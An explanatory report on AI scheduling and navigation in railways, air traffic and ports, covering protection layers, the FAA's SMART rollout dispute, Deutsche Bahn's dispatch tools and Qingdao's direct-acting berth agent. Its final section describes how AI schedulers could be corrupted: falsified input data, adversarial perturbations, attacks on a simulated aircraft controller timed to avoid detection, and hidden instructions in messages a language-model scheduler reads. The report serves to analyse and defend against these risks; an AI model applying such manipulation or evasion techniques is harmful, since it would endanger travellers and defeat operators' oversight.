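# AI scheduling and navigation in railways, airports and ports: compromise, mass disruption and human override

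## What do scheduling and navigation systems do, and what keeps vehicles apart?

Staff on railways, in air traffic services, and at airports and ports use scheduling and navigation systems, made up of software and working procedures, to decide which vehicle goes where, when and in what order. For example, they decide which of two late trains crosses a junction first, how many flights may head for a foggy airport in the next hour, and which ship gets a berth. Operators have used conventional software for these decisions for decades and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), much of which learns its behaviour from data or from practice in a simulator. A fault in this software, or an attack on it, can affect many travellers at once.

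Whether a compromised scheduling or navigation system can injure people depends mostly on the difference between planning and protection. A planning system is software that decides order, timing, route or resources. A protection system is the equipment or procedure that keeps vehicles from colliding, and a plan has to pass it before taking effect. A railway planning system can send two trains towards the same stretch of track, but if the signalling works, one of them waits at a red signal.

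### A train

In Germany, planners build the timetable in stages over several months. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, a page from the country's rail digitalisation programme, more than 40,000 trains run on the network every day. When one is late, dispatchers in the operations centres of Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, reorder trains or move them to another track or route, and one change tends to force others. They do most of this by hand, but the programme plans to automate much of it with AI, starting in 2029 around Stuttgart.

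Some railway control rooms already use traffic management software. According to ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy paper by Britain's Office of Rail and Road, this software gathers data from various systems, finds where trains will get in each other's way, and delivers plans or options that avoid the conflict. If an option takes effect only once a person accepts it, the software is an advisory system. Automatic route setting, which ORR's *Annex A* defines as algorithms for optimising the routing of trains, is a direct-acting system because it can request a route for each approaching train without asking the signaller every time.

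An interlocking prevents conflicting train movements, whether a signaller or software requests them. Once it has locked a route for one train, it will not clear a signal for another train to cross that route. This requires detecting where trains are, often with track circuits. In a track circuit, a power source sends current through the rails to a relay at the far end of a section. A train's wheels and axles short the circuit, the relay loses its current, and the section counts as occupied. The design is fail-safe because a broken wire also cuts the relay's current, so the section counts as occupied and traffic stops.

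A driver can still miss a red lineside signal. British main lines therefore also use the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast or passes one without authority. ORR says the system has cut the risk from trains passing red signals by about 85%, and reports no main-line deaths from that cause since the 1999 regulations that required the equipment.

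The European Train Control System (ETCS), a common European standard that moves the signals into the driver's cab, supervises the train all the way. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *European Train Control System (ETCS)* sets out the steps for the version that works by radio:

1. The signal box detects trains, secures the route and passes this information to a control computer, the radio block centre.
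2. The centre adds the speed limits, the gradients and the positions of all trains in its area. It then radios the train an exclusive movement authority, which is permission to run over a given stretch that no other train may use.
3. The unit on board works out the safe speed for every point along that stretch from the train's length and braking distance, and makes sure that the train keeps to it.
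4. At short intervals the unit reports the train's position, correcting its own estimate at markers in the track.

Planning software sends its requests to the systems that keep trains apart, so it can request a poor order of trains but cannot authorize two trains to occupy the same stretch of track at once.

Signalling equipment can fail in the dangerous direction, which engineers call a "wrong-side failure". This happened in the Clapham Junction accident of 1988, and ORR regards such failures as the main signalling risk that remains. ETCS also depends on the data staff enter. If they understate a train's braking power, the train brakes early and wastes capacity. If they overstate it, the on-board unit can no longer supervise speeds and stopping points safely. ORR worries most about these errors on freight trains, because their make-up changes from trip to trip.

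### A flight

Airlines set their departure times months ahead. On the day, flow managers compare planned flights with the capacity of the airspace and runways. In the United States they work at a national command centre and use the Traffic Flow Management System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is replacing that system because of its age, according to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*. If a storm halves an airport's capacity, flow managers can hold incoming flights at their departure airports. In Europe the intergovernmental body EUROCONTROL allocates take-off slots for the same purpose.

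The airline or its ground handler estimates the target off-block time, when the aircraft will be ready to leave its stand. Air traffic control then uses the order of all waiting departures to calculate a target time for starting the engines. Munich Airport (2023) says this calculation accounts for both local conditions and the state of the wider network. Under Schiphol's *A-CDM Manual*, the procedure for sharing such data at Amsterdam's airport, controllers issue the start-up time three hours before the off-block time, but the displays show it only for the last 40 minutes. Munich Airport's advice to airlines explains that pushback drivers and de-icing crews also use the off-block estimate to know when to arrive, and that it feeds the allocation of slots across Europe, so a careless estimate at one gate affects operations well beyond it.

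Other software, called a departure manager, puts departures in order for the runway. Under the ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, it has to work closely with an arrival manager wherever take-offs and landings share a runway. When the aircraft reaches its stand at its destination, the system automatically checks whether it can still make its next departure.

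None of these programs keeps two aircraft apart in flight. *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a paper by the secretariat of ICAO, the UN's aviation body, divides that work into three layers. Strategic conflict management thins out traffic at the planning stage. Separation provision keeps aircraft at set minimum distances, and in controlled airspace air traffic controllers do most of this with radar and radio. Collision avoidance is the last layer, used when separation has already failed. ICAO insisted that collision avoidance must not depend on any component used for separation, and that nobody may count on it when calculating whether separation is safe enough.

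On airliners, the last layer of protection against collision is a device usually known as TCAS. It detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground and recommends a climb or a descent. FAA's *ACAS/TCAS* (2022) describes it as a "last resort". Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must by law follow this advice at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must then not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, whereas ETCS can apply a train's brakes.

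No layer of protection prevented the collision over Washington on 29 January 2025, in which an army helicopter and a regional jet fell into the Potomac and 67 people died. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, by the US accident investigator NTSB, gives the probable cause as a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and overreliance on pilots keeping apart by eye. One controller was handling both the helicopter position and the tower's local position, and neither crew received a safety alert. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend because the aircraft was too low. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alert.

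The NTSB listed an unsustainable arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling practices as contributing factors, because they regularly strained the tower staff and "degraded safety over time". Neither AI nor sabotage appears among the causes. A plan can gradually weaken a protection system in this way without bypassing it, at least where that system consists of people.

### A container ship

Container lines promise most ports a weekly call. Weather and delays at the previous port shift arrival times, so the terminal's planners have to keep revising which ship gets which section of quay.

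As the ship nears the coast, it comes within range of a vessel traffic service, a shore station that monitors shipping and gives crews information and advice. When the tanker Stena Immaculate approached the Humber estuary in March 2025, the local service advised it to anchor five miles north of a light float and clear of any pipeline (Crisp, 2025, *No dedicated lookouts on collision vessels*). The master stays in charge of navigation throughout. The IMO, the UN's shipping body, mentions the need to calm fears that shore stations would intrude on that responsibility as part of the background to its 1985 guidelines (*Vessel Traffic Services*).

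Once the ship is alongside, the terminal operating system takes over. The port company DP World, in *Terminal Operating System*, defines it as covering the order of loading and unloading, the location of every container in the yard, and the entry and exit of trucks. Such systems also allocate equipment, storage space and inland transport, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Embedding AI in Port and Terminal Operations*. If the yard records are wrong, staff don't know which stack a container is in.

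Ships at sea have no interlocking, and ordinary merchant ships do not brake automatically when another ship is ahead. Avoiding a collision depends on the bridge watch deciding to act. The watch consists of a lookout and an officer, who uses radar, radio and the view from the bridge. MarineLink's *Watchkeepers Could Have Avoided Collision with VHF Communication* summarises the international collision regulations, which require ships to take avoiding action in ample time and make it large enough for the other ship to notice.

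In October 2023 the cargo ships Verity and Polesie collided in the German Bight. Verity sank in less than five minutes and five of its seven crew died. Both watchkeepers were willing to pass far too close although they had room to manoeuvre, and the shore service stepped in late, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026), which covers the findings of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The MAIB also investigated an April 2024 collision off Scotland, described in Baird Maritime's *Assumptions led to tanker and trawler collision in Firth of Clyde*, in which the tanker Apache ran into the trawler Serinah. The trawler was visible on the tanker's radar at 4.4 nautical miles, and a deckhand on the trawler could see the tanker at about five. At 15:00, with 0.8 miles left, the tanker's officers were discussing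 whether the trawler would cross their bow. They selected it as a radar target at 15:02, and the ships collided at 15:03.

The day after the Stena Immaculate anchored, the container ship Solong hit it at about 16 knots in patchy visibility, with one man on watch and no dedicated lookout on either bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*.

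Accident reports cover only the watches that failed, so these cases give no failure rate and cannot prove that a voyage is riskier than a train journey. They do show that no equipment stepped in when the crews misjudged. Better screens may not solve that problem. The MAIB concluded in 2025 that "humans do not make good monitors" and that watchkeepers are often reluctant to switch on the alerts that would warn them, according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. Separation is strongest on a modern railway, where equipment enforces it. In the air, people enforce it with an independent device as backup, while at sea it depends on the crew's judgement.

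### How planning software reaches a decision

Most planning software uses mathematical optimisation. A programmer writes the decision as variables (which train goes first), constraints (one train to a section) and a quantity to minimise (total delay), and a solver searches for the best combination. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) note in *Flatland-RL* that rescheduling trains after a disruption is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The Swiss railway where several of them worked runs more than 10,000 trains a day over more than 13,000 switches, so in practice controllers accept a good solution they can get in time.

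In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead of rules, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. For instance, a model trained on years of past arrivals can forecast when a ship will reach the port.

In reinforcement learning the software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Flatland, the simulator that Mohanty and colleagues built, shows this in miniature. Trains move on a grid, and at every step each one goes forward, turns left, turns right, halts or carries on as before. The reward for train *i* at time *t* is

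r_i(t) = α · r_local + β · r_global + r_penalty

The local term is −1 at each step until the train arrives and 0 afterwards. The global term is 0 until all trains have arrived, then 1 for every train. The penalty applies to illegal moves, but the designers set it to zero in their 2020 competition. The weights α and β determine how much a train's own progress counts relative to the success of the whole network.

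Flatland also has a crude protection system. A train moves only if the track allows it and no other train will occupy the next cell, so a badly trained program can jam the whole grid but cannot cause a collision.

### What interference could do

Compromise means deliberate interference that makes a system unavailable or causes it to produce wrong output. Staff notice an unavailable system at once and switch to fallback operation, running the service by hand or with simpler tools. Wrong output is harder to spot because its effects can look like routine problems. If someone falsified off-block times at an airport, pushback crews would wait beside aircraft that were not ready and flights would miss their slots, as also happens on ordinary days.

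A corrupted planning system mainly causes delay, which leads to economic loss through missed connections, idle cranes and late cargo. These losses can continue for days after the delay ends. A dangerous plan still has to get past an interlocking, a controller or a watchkeeper, so people get hurt only if that protection also fails.

The two failures may be linked, however. The Washington findings suggest that an overfull schedule can tire the people who keep vehicles apart, and a tampered schedule could presumably do the same. Stopping traffic is also risky. When signalling equipment fails, railway staff get trains moving again using procedures that ORR calls vulnerable, because they have few engineering controls and depend on people following the rules and communicating well. Ports have even fewer safeguards. If a false berth plan did nothing more than fill an anchorage with waiting ships,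 the watch on each ship's bridge would still be the only protection against the next arrival hitting one of them.

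## Which decisions does AI already make?

AI software already forecasts air traffic, suggests which train should go first and assigns ships to berths, but operators give it very different amounts of authority. In American air traffic management and German railway control rooms, a person must accept a recommendation before it takes effect. One Chinese port reportedly lets its software instruct equipment directly. The evidence on these systems comes mainly from operators' statements, press reports and letters from legislators, and covers ordinary use rather than attacks.

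### How an air traffic recommendation travels

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI system that forecasts congestion and recommends changes to flight times and routes. The FAA started with traffic at the three main airports around Washington. According to FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is an enhancement within Flow Management Data and Services, the planned replacement for the agency's old traffic flow software. Air Space Intelligence supplies both under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The company previously made software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, and WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* describes the FAA project as a much bigger test for the company.

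SMART predicts where demand could exceed capacity, so that planners can reroute flights before a queue builds up. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

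Suppose a thunderstorm is forecast to close a route into Reagan National at five in the afternoon. The Washington specialists might receive a recommendation from SMART that flights from the south take a longer route around the storm or leave 20 minutes later. They can reject it or forward it to the command centre, which can compare it with everything else happening in the country. The managers of the en route centre that would receive the extra traffic can still turn it down. SMART is an advisory system in this use because three groups of people see its recommendation before an aircraft changes course.

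The person who accepts an AI recommendation is usually not the one who handles its consequences. Local managers decide whether to accept it, and controllers remain responsible for keeping the rerouted aircraft apart (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

The command centre can also restrict traffic itself. FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists the measures available, including reroutes, required distances between aircraft on the same route, ground delay programmes and ground stops. A ground delay programme makes flights wait before departure, while a ground stop halts the departures it covers. If the command centre imposed one of these measures because of a SMART forecast, airlines would have to follow it, even though the forecast was only advice.

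Airlines can also receive SMART's suggestions more directly. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating the tool with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Bedford said that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm, but he did not say that anyone had tested the tool on that day's data.

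SMART gives staff more time for review than most planning systems do. The FAA wants it to help them plan "hours, days and even weeks ahead", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. SMART also updates its forecasts and recommendations through the day. Staff may have much less time to review a reroute around a growing storm than a change to next week's schedule, which they have time to discuss in a meeting.

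The FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and routes before departure, Shepardson reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. Bedford had told a Senate hearing earlier in the year that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself instead of relying on airlines "to simply schedule however they want". If the agency pursues that aim, software like SMART will influence which flights an airline can run at popular times, which has commercial as well as operational consequences.

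### What the FAA's figures show

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft cruising between airports. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

These are the agency's own figures, and they are small. The 180 flights in the 50 days since the launch average fewer than four a day across three busy airports. The total saving is about 30 hours of flying time and 14,400 gallons of fuel. The low number does not show that SMART works badly, because a cautious start would also explain it.

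The averages also omit information needed to judge the tool. A saving of 10 minutes depends on an estimate of how long the flight would have taken on its original route, and on whether experienced staff would have found the better route anyway. The rerouted flights might also have delayed others by using airspace those flights needed. Testing this would require comparing delays across the whole network, for example on similar days with and without SMART. The FAA gave one example from outside Washington, a cargo flight to Dallas–Fort Worth for which SMART suggested a shorter route. It neither identified the flight nor published data on the effect on passenger aircraft, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026).

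The expansion also came faster than officials had suggested. In June an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department would "slow roll" the tool and travellers might notice a gradual improvement by the following summer. The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period but expanded SMART nationwide on day 50. Bedford explained that airlines and others in the industry had asked to try it on routes outside the capital region.

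### The dispute over testing

A month before the expansion, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for a pause. They wrote to Duffy and Bedford on 9 October that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train aviation safety staff on the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where the midair collision of January 2025 took place.

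The letter's questions on human authority address what "a person decides" leaves open. The lawmakers asked how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give a SMART recommendation compared with other factors, whether staff could override one after their local leadership had accepted it, and how the FAA would document that. They also asked whether the agency logged each acceptance and refusal. Without such a log, nobody could tell whether managers examined the recommendations or approved nearly all of them out of habit, a risk the lawmakers raised by citing research on automation bias.

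In their letter, the lawmakers also asked which AI models SMART used, how the FAA had checked their accuracy, and how they performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They asked whether the agency had completed its usual safety risk assessment and whether it had skipped or shortened any review step to meet the September date. They requested answers by 19 October. Ryan and Pope both report that the announcement of the expansion did not address the questions about testing and training.

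The FAA also left out the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, which said at the launch that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on controllers. The FAA therefore introduced SMART without its main source of organised advice from the people who handle the traffic, although that alone does not establish whether the tool is safe. Controllers would be well placed to notice a recommendation that looks efficient on a map but creates an awkward crossing in their airspace.

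Officials have answered mostly by describing the limits of SMART's authority. MeriTalk quotes the FAA as saying that its staff review all recommendations and that local leaders "can choose to accept or pass on these scheduling suggestions". Duffy called the software essentially "dumb AI". Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* also reports officials as saying that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the wider rollout. Bedford told the House subcommittee that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that a safety officer works within the project. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any.

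If the separation Bedford described works as he says, it is an important safeguard, because a fault in SMART could produce a poor schedule without altering a controller's radar picture or sending a false instruction to a pilot. But a wrong forecast could still lead managers to send more aircraft into a sector than its staff can comfortably handle, the kind of strain that contributed to the Washington collision. SMART takes controller staffing into account, which should help it avoid such overloads, but only testing can show how reliably it does.

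On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports their concern that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This criticism fits the technology less well than some others. Hallucination normally refers to invented statements from generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, whereas SMART uses predictive AI and machine learning, according to Davis. Predictive models fail in other ways, for instance when the weather or traffic differs from anything in their training data, and a wrong number presented with high confidence can be harder to spot than an absurd sentence.

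The argument intensified after 13 November, when a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop flights across the country three days after it had expanded SMART. House Democrats cited the stoppage in a further letter and asked what backup existed if SMART itself failed, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The failure appears to be unrelated to SMART. Bedford traced it to a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

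### How a railway scheduler chooses

Deutsche Bahn also uses AI to advise its dispatchers. A tool called ADA-PMB suggests how to deal with conflicts between trains, and a dispatcher accepts or rejects each suggestion. There are similar tools for the S-Bahn, the suburban railways of large German cities. Digitale Schiene Deutschland plans a more automated system, the Capacity and Traffic Management System, from 2029.

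Such software has to decide, for example, which of two trains goes first through a junction that each needs for 4 minutes. An express is due there at 10:00 but will not arrive until 10:03, and a regional train is due at 10:02 and running on time. If the express goes first, it enters 3 minutes late and clears the junction at 10:07, so the regional train enters 5 minutes late. If the regional train goes first, it enters on time and clears the junction at 10:06, so the express enters 6 minutes late.

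| Order | Express delay | Regional delay | Total, all minutes equal | Total, express minutes counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express first | 3 min | 5 min | 8 | 14 |
| Regional first | 6 min | 0 min | 6 | 18 |

If every minute of delay counts equally, the software sends the regional train first, because that causes 6 minutes of delay in total instead of 8. A railway might instead count each minute of the express's delay three times, perhaps because the express carries more passengers or has more connections to make. The weighted totals are then 3 × 3 + 5 = 14 if the express goes first and 3 × 6 + 0 = 18 if the regional train does, so the software sends the express first.

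An optimisation program would write the same problem as

minimise C = w · d_E + d_R

where d_E and d_R are the delays of the express and the regional train in minutes, and w is the weight of an express minute. The constraints say that neither train can enter before it arrives, and that whichever goes second must enter at least 4 minutes after the first. Sending the express first costs 3w + 5, and sending the regional train first costs 6w. The two are equal when w is 5/3, so the express should go first whenever the railway counts its minutes at more than about 1.67 times those of the regional train.

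The choice of w is a judgement about whose time matters more. Managers make it when they configure the software, possibly years before the two trains meet. A dispatcher who sees only "express first" cannot tell whether the software found a better order or merely applied a priority that makes no sense that morning, when the express may be nearly empty and the regional train full of schoolchildren. A useful advisory system would therefore show the expected delay to each train along with its recommendation. The recommended order also depends on the forecast that the express will arrive at 10:03, so a wrong forecast can change it.

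Real networks are much harder because each choice affects the next. A regional train that leaves the junction 5 minutes late may reach a single-track section just as another train enters from the far end. Ten trains competing for one junction can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, even without considering other tracks or routes. Optimisation software avoids checking them all by discarding large groups of orders that cannot beat the best one found so far, but it must search again when the situation changes.

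### Learning to dispatch in a simulator

Digitale Schiene Deutschland uses multi-agent reinforcement learning for its planned traffic management system. Several decision-makers, called agents, learn in the same environment, and each can control one train. Most of the computation takes place during training, so the finished software can respond quickly without searching through all the options again.

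In Flatland, the simulator that Mohanty and colleagues built, training runs as follows:

1. The simulator creates a railway network and gives each train a starting point and a destination.
2. At every time step, each agent receives an observation. In one version this is a tree of the routes open to its train, with information about the distance to the destination and other trains on the way.
3. Each agent picks an action, such as moving forward or halting.
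4. The simulator moves the trains, may cause some of them to break down for a while, and returns a reward to each agent.
5. The learning program uses the rewards to adjust the agents' decision rule, then repeats the process over many different networks.

One common way to make the adjustment is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects this estimate:

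Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and γ determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose the program estimates the value of halting before a junction at −12, because it predicts that the train will need another 12 steps. The train halts, and that step counts as −1. The track ahead has since cleared, so the best next action has an estimated value of −8, which makes the new estimate for halting −9. With η at 0.1 and γ at 1, the program raises its old estimate by a tenth of the difference, to −11.7. If halting there keeps turning out well, the estimate continues to rise, and the program learns to make the train wait at that kind of junction. A large rail network has too many situations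 to list, so a neural network estimates the values.

The reward formula determines whether trains learn to cooperate. With Flatland's local term alone, a train that waits for another loses points and gains nothing from the other's progress. The global term makes giving way worthwhile if it prevents a jam, but it also slows learning. When one of fifty trains fails to arrive, all fifty lose the global reward, and the result doesn't show which train caused the blockage. The agents also keep changing their behaviour as they learn, so giving way may increase a train's reward early in training but not after the other trains have changed.

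These weights have the same effect as the express weight at the junction, but they are harder to trace. A dispatcher can recalculate 14 against 18, but a trained neural network's trade-offs lie in a very large number of internal values, and the practical way to discover them is to run the network in many situations and observe its decisions. An optimisation program can also often calculate how far its current plan could be from the best possible one, which a learned decision rule does not do by itself.

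A search program rather than a learned one won Flatland's 2020 competition, so learning does not automatically beat optimisation. The result is six years old and comes from a simplified grid, so it does not show which method would run trains better around Stuttgart. Still, a railway should test a learned scheduler against a good optimiser as well as against its present manual methods, because software that staff can check more easily might also improve on manual dispatching.

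### A port that lets software act

A berth planner's problem is similar to the railway dispatcher's. Two ships, one of them late, may need the same stretch of quay, and the planner has to weigh each ship's waiting time against crane use and the distance to the containers in the yard. Ships take hours to load and unload, so the planner usually has more time to decide than a dispatcher does at a junction.

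The port of Qingdao in eastern China appears to have given its software more authority than the FAA or Deutsche Bahn has given theirs. Its Berth Planning Agent, software that carries out a task through several steps by itself, reportedly sends instructions directly to equipment. If that is accurate, the agent is a direct-acting system, and staff supervise its work as a whole instead of approving each instruction.

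Software that acts without human approval saves time but removes a chance to notice mistakes. If a SMART specialist doubts a reroute, the flight keeps its old plan, but if a direct-acting port system assigns the wrong berth, cranes and vehicles may already be moving before a supervisor sees the error. The port can limit the consequences by restricting which instructions the software may send and by giving staff a way to stop it. Without knowing these details, it is hard to judge the risk from a system's name or its use of AI.

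Direct action is nothing new in transport, so the comparison below also includes a conventional example, automatic route setting on British railways.

| System | Decision | Who approves | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, United States (in use, still in validation) | Which flights to reroute or reschedule | Washington specialists review it, the command centre passes it on, and local managers accept or reject it | Hours to weeks ahead, with updates during the day |
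| ADA-PMB and S-Bahn tools, Germany (in use) | How to resolve conflicts between trains | The dispatcher | While trains are running |
| Capacity and Traffic Management System, Germany (planned from 2029) | Order, track and route of trains | The plan is to automate much of what dispatchers now decide | While trains are running |
| Berth Planning Agent, Qingdao (reported in use) | Which ship uses which berth, with instructions to equipment | Reportedly no person for each instruction | Instructions go straight to equipment |
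| Automatic route setting, Britain (conventional software, in use) | Which route to request for an approaching train | No person for each request, but the interlocking must allow it | As each train approaches |

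## How could an AI scheduler's decisions be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt an AI scheduler's decisions in five main ways. They can falsify the data it receives during operation, corrupt the examples it learns from, change the goals or limits that managers have set, or tamper with the software before the operator installs it. If the scheduler uses a language model, they can also hide instructions in a message it reads.

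The experimental evidence comes from computer simulations of aircraft, drones and power grids, and from a test on road-traffic data. For questions that no test has addressed, such as how long an operator would take to notice corrupted decisions, the best available answers come from reasoning about how the software works.

### A false arrival time at the junction

Input manipulation means falsifying the data a working system receives. In the earlier junction example, an express due at 10:00 will arrive at 10:03, and each minute of its delay counts three times. With correct data, the software sends the express ahead of the regional train, for a weighted delay of 14.

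Suppose someone changes the express's forecast arrival to 10:07.

| Order | Cost the software calculates (express at 10:07) | Real cost (express at 10:03) |
|---|---|---|
| Express first | 30 | 14 |
| Regional first | 21 | 18 |

The software sends the regional train first, because 21 is less than 30. The express arrives at 10:03 anyway, finds the junction occupied and waits until 10:06. The actual penalty is therefore 18 instead of 14.

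The two trains can cross safely in either order, so the interlocking has nothing to reject. AI is also unlikely to be making the interlocking's decisions. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), staff of the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy in AI models, they write, while functions such as interlocking must have fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours.

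The dispatcher also has little reason to reject the order. If the display shows the expected delay to each train, the software will have calculated those delays from the false forecast, so the wrong order will look right. Punctuality figures might not reveal the error. Without the weighting, the two trains lose 6 minutes in total instead of 8, so a manager who counts raw minutes would see a slight improvement.

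A false delay of just over a minute, rather than 4, would be enough to change the decision. With a forecast time of 10:04, both orders score 18, and with any later time the scheduler favours the regional train. Errors of about a minute are presumably common even in forecasts that nobody has tampered with.

To feed a scheduler false data, an attacker needs a way to write to a source it relies on. That could be a train operator's account for reporting delays, an airline's account for reporting off-block times, or a connection between two systems. None of these gives control of the scheduler, and many people hold such accounts for legitimate reasons. Attackers can also falsify some position signals by radio, without any account.

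Each false value soon becomes visible as an error, because the express arrives 4 minutes earlier than forecast. Staff would probably attribute a single early arrival to a bad forecast. If it happened every morning, anyone who routinely compared forecasts with arrivals would find the pattern within days, but without that comparison it could continue for months.

### The most damaging error within a limit

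An attacker with access to many values at once has to choose which ones to change and by how much. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem:

maximise C(s(x + δ), x), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the true data and δ is the false change. The software chooses the schedule s(x + δ) based on the falsified data, and C is the cost of running that schedule in real conditions. The limit ε keeps the change small enough to pass for ordinary error, for instance by allowing no arrival time to move by more than 4 minutes. x appears on its own at the end because the trains run in real conditions even though the software plans with false data.

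At the junction, x is the express's real delay of 3 minutes, δ is the extra 4 minutes, and the resulting cost is 18. With only two possible orders, the attacker can't raise the cost any higher. On a network with hundreds of trains, a few well-chosen errors could do much more harm than the same number of random ones, and finding those well-chosen errors takes a computer search.

Machine learning researchers call an input with such a change an adversarial example. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also give the defender's version of the idea, a certificate c for a particular input:

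if ‖δ‖ < c, then f(x + δ) = f(x)

No change smaller than c can alter the output f. The junction decision has a certificate of 1 minute, but that figure applies only to that situation. If the express were really going to arrive at 10:03:50, the certificate would shrink to 10 seconds.

The damage also shrinks. With the express arriving at 10:03:50, the right order causes about 17.3 weighted minutes of delay and the wrong one causes 18, so the attacker adds less than one weighted minute. More generally, if an optimisation program finds the best schedule and the penalty for delay rises smoothly, small errors in its data can push it only into slightly worse schedules. An attacker who wants a much worse schedule needs to introduce a larger error or many small ones. The rule weakens where the penalty jumps, for example if one more minute makes a trainload of passengers miss the last connection of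 the night.

A neural network comes with no such assurance. It applies a learned decision rule without calculating the cost of each alternative, and in principle a tiny change in its input can move it from a good action to a very bad one. This is one reason for an operator to choose an optimiser over a learned scheduler.

### Simulated attacks on learned controllers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in transport, reported in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*. They trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft to its destination as quickly as possible while keeping its distance from other flights on fixed airways. They then distorted the network's observations by small amounts, using its internals to work out which distortions would most harm its choices.

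They also limited how often the attacker could act, since constant interference is easier to detect. If k_t is 1 when the attacker interferes at time step t and 0 otherwise, the limit is

k_0 + k_1 + … + k_(T−1) ≤ N

The attacker therefore has to save its N interventions for the moments when they will do the most damage. In the simulation, well-timed interference caused as many collisions as interference at every step, with about a quarter of the interventions. An aircraft far from any other has time to recover from a bad turn, but one about to cross another's path may not. Similarly, most of a scheduler's decisions are easy to revise, but a few are not, such as letting a slow train onto a single-track line.

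The collisions reveal little about SMART or Deutsche Bahn's tools, because the simulated network was responsible for keeping aircraft apart. That is a protection system's job, whereas those tools only advise on plans. The method could target the aircraft's progress towards its destination instead of its safety, which is closer to what a corrupted scheduler would do. The attacker in this experiment knew the network's internal values, which an outsider normally would not.

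Keeping those values secret may do little to stop an attacker. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, point out that drones broadcast their positions and speeds without encryption, and that an attacker could use those broadcasts to build an imitation of a drone's decision rule. Train running times and ship positions are often public too, so someone could study how a scheduler tends to react without breaking into it.

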